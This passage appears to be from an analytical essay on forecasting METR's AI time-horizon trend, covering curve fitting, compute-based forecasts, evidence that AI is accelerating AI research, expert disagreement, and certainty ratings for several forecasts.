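METR fits an exponential trend because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually outpaces an exponential. It did not adopt an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

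That is a sensible reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. Suppose horizons are doubling every four months and will level off at 100 times today's value. So far the S-shaped curve would have stayed within 1% of the exponential, far too close for METR's tests to distinguish them. Three years from now, horizons would be 512 times today's value on the exponential and 84 times on the S-shaped curve.

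The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so part of the rapid growth in those years may come from the scale. Horizons kept rising beyond that stretch, from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours in the eight months after GPT-5, so the uneven scale doesn't by itself predict a slowdown.

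### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues tried to forecast horizons from their cause instead of from the calendar. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If both the horizon and total research compute have grown at steady rates, it follows that the two growth rates are proportional:

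future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

So if compute starts to grow half as fast, the horizon's doubling time doubles. The table shows the effect on a horizon that starts at 16 hours, counting 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |
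| 7 months | 24 months | 4.1 years |
| 14 months | 47 months | 8.1 years |

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that assumption, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the progress toward a later milestone falls in the slow period. If returns to compute are also shrinking, as the flattening in their data weakly suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

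The starting point of this forecast is already out of date. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would have given 16 hours around November 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached that by April. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It reasons that a developer who uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that part a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute, it can't grow much faster than the total.

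Because the forecast treats compute as the only limit on algorithmic research, it also rules out AI systems speeding up research on their own. Whitfill and colleagues checked a version that includes human researchers and found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result would change much more if AI systems did a large part of the research, since the supply of labour could then grow as fast as the models improve.

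There is some evidence that this has begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. However, Whitfill and colleagues' equation uses total research compute, which includes experiments as well as training. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

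Outsiders can't settle the question. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it.

### What the forecasters disagree about

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that if the recent trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also extends the recent trend, using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 update. The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggesting that AI able to build its own successors without people may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation and lists ways it could fail.

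The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied how AI progress depends on compute, expects that progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance that it does is 80%, so someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

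Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the panel and METR measure different things. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. Someone could expect AI to reach one-month time horizons on METR's tasks in 2027 and still expect AGI decades later.

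The main disagreement is over how well success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam argues that it carries over badly. He calculates that inside OpenAI and Google, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively, while forecasts based on METR's scale imply tasks 33 and 41 times longer. Some gap is expected, because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of more than threefold.

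If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, models would reach the forecast horizons about five doublings late, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts, and if that continues, the forecasts are wrong about the rate as well as the level. One weakness in his evidence is that researchers probably give models harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. Ruling this out would require data on the same kinds of task over time.

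### Rating the forecasts

GRADE's guidance on prognosis starts observational evidence at high certainty, because a prediction of what will happen is not a claim about its cause. A forecast that only extends the trend can also start at high certainty, but a forecast of the effects of a compute slowdown is a causal claim and starts at low.

| Forecast | Starts at | Main reason for a change | Rating |
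|---|---|---|---|
| The next leading models will score higher on METR's tasks than today's | High | Rated down for indirectness | Moderate |
| The 50% horizon will reach one month by the end of 2028 | High | Rated down twice for indirectness and once for imprecision | Very low |
| A slowdown in compute would slow the growth of horizons | Low | Rated up for the gradient within model families, then down for indirectness | Low |
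| OpenAI's planned slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by four years | Low | Rated down for imprecision | Very low |

The second forecast is imprecise because its date depends heavily on the doubling time. Counting from April 2026, a one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2027 if the doubling time is four months and in 2030 if it is fourteen. The fourth depends on a company's spending plan, which may change every year, and under Brozek and colleagues' rule the forecast would be no more certain than that plan. Over a few months the plan hardly matters, since developers can only use chips that already exist. Forecasts that span fewer doublings therefore deserve more trust.

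The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply. The arithmetic supports a range this wide. If METR's time horizon starts at 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every fourteen months, it reaches about six working weeks at the end of 2030. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 130 working years, though the scale would probably stop being meaningful before then because METR could not time tasks anywhere near that long.

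The report calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected. Waiting is most useful when it brings evidence that can change the decision. Testing the next generation of models would show within months whether horizons were still doubling at the recent pace, but a forecast for 2030 can't be directly tested until the models of 2030 exist.
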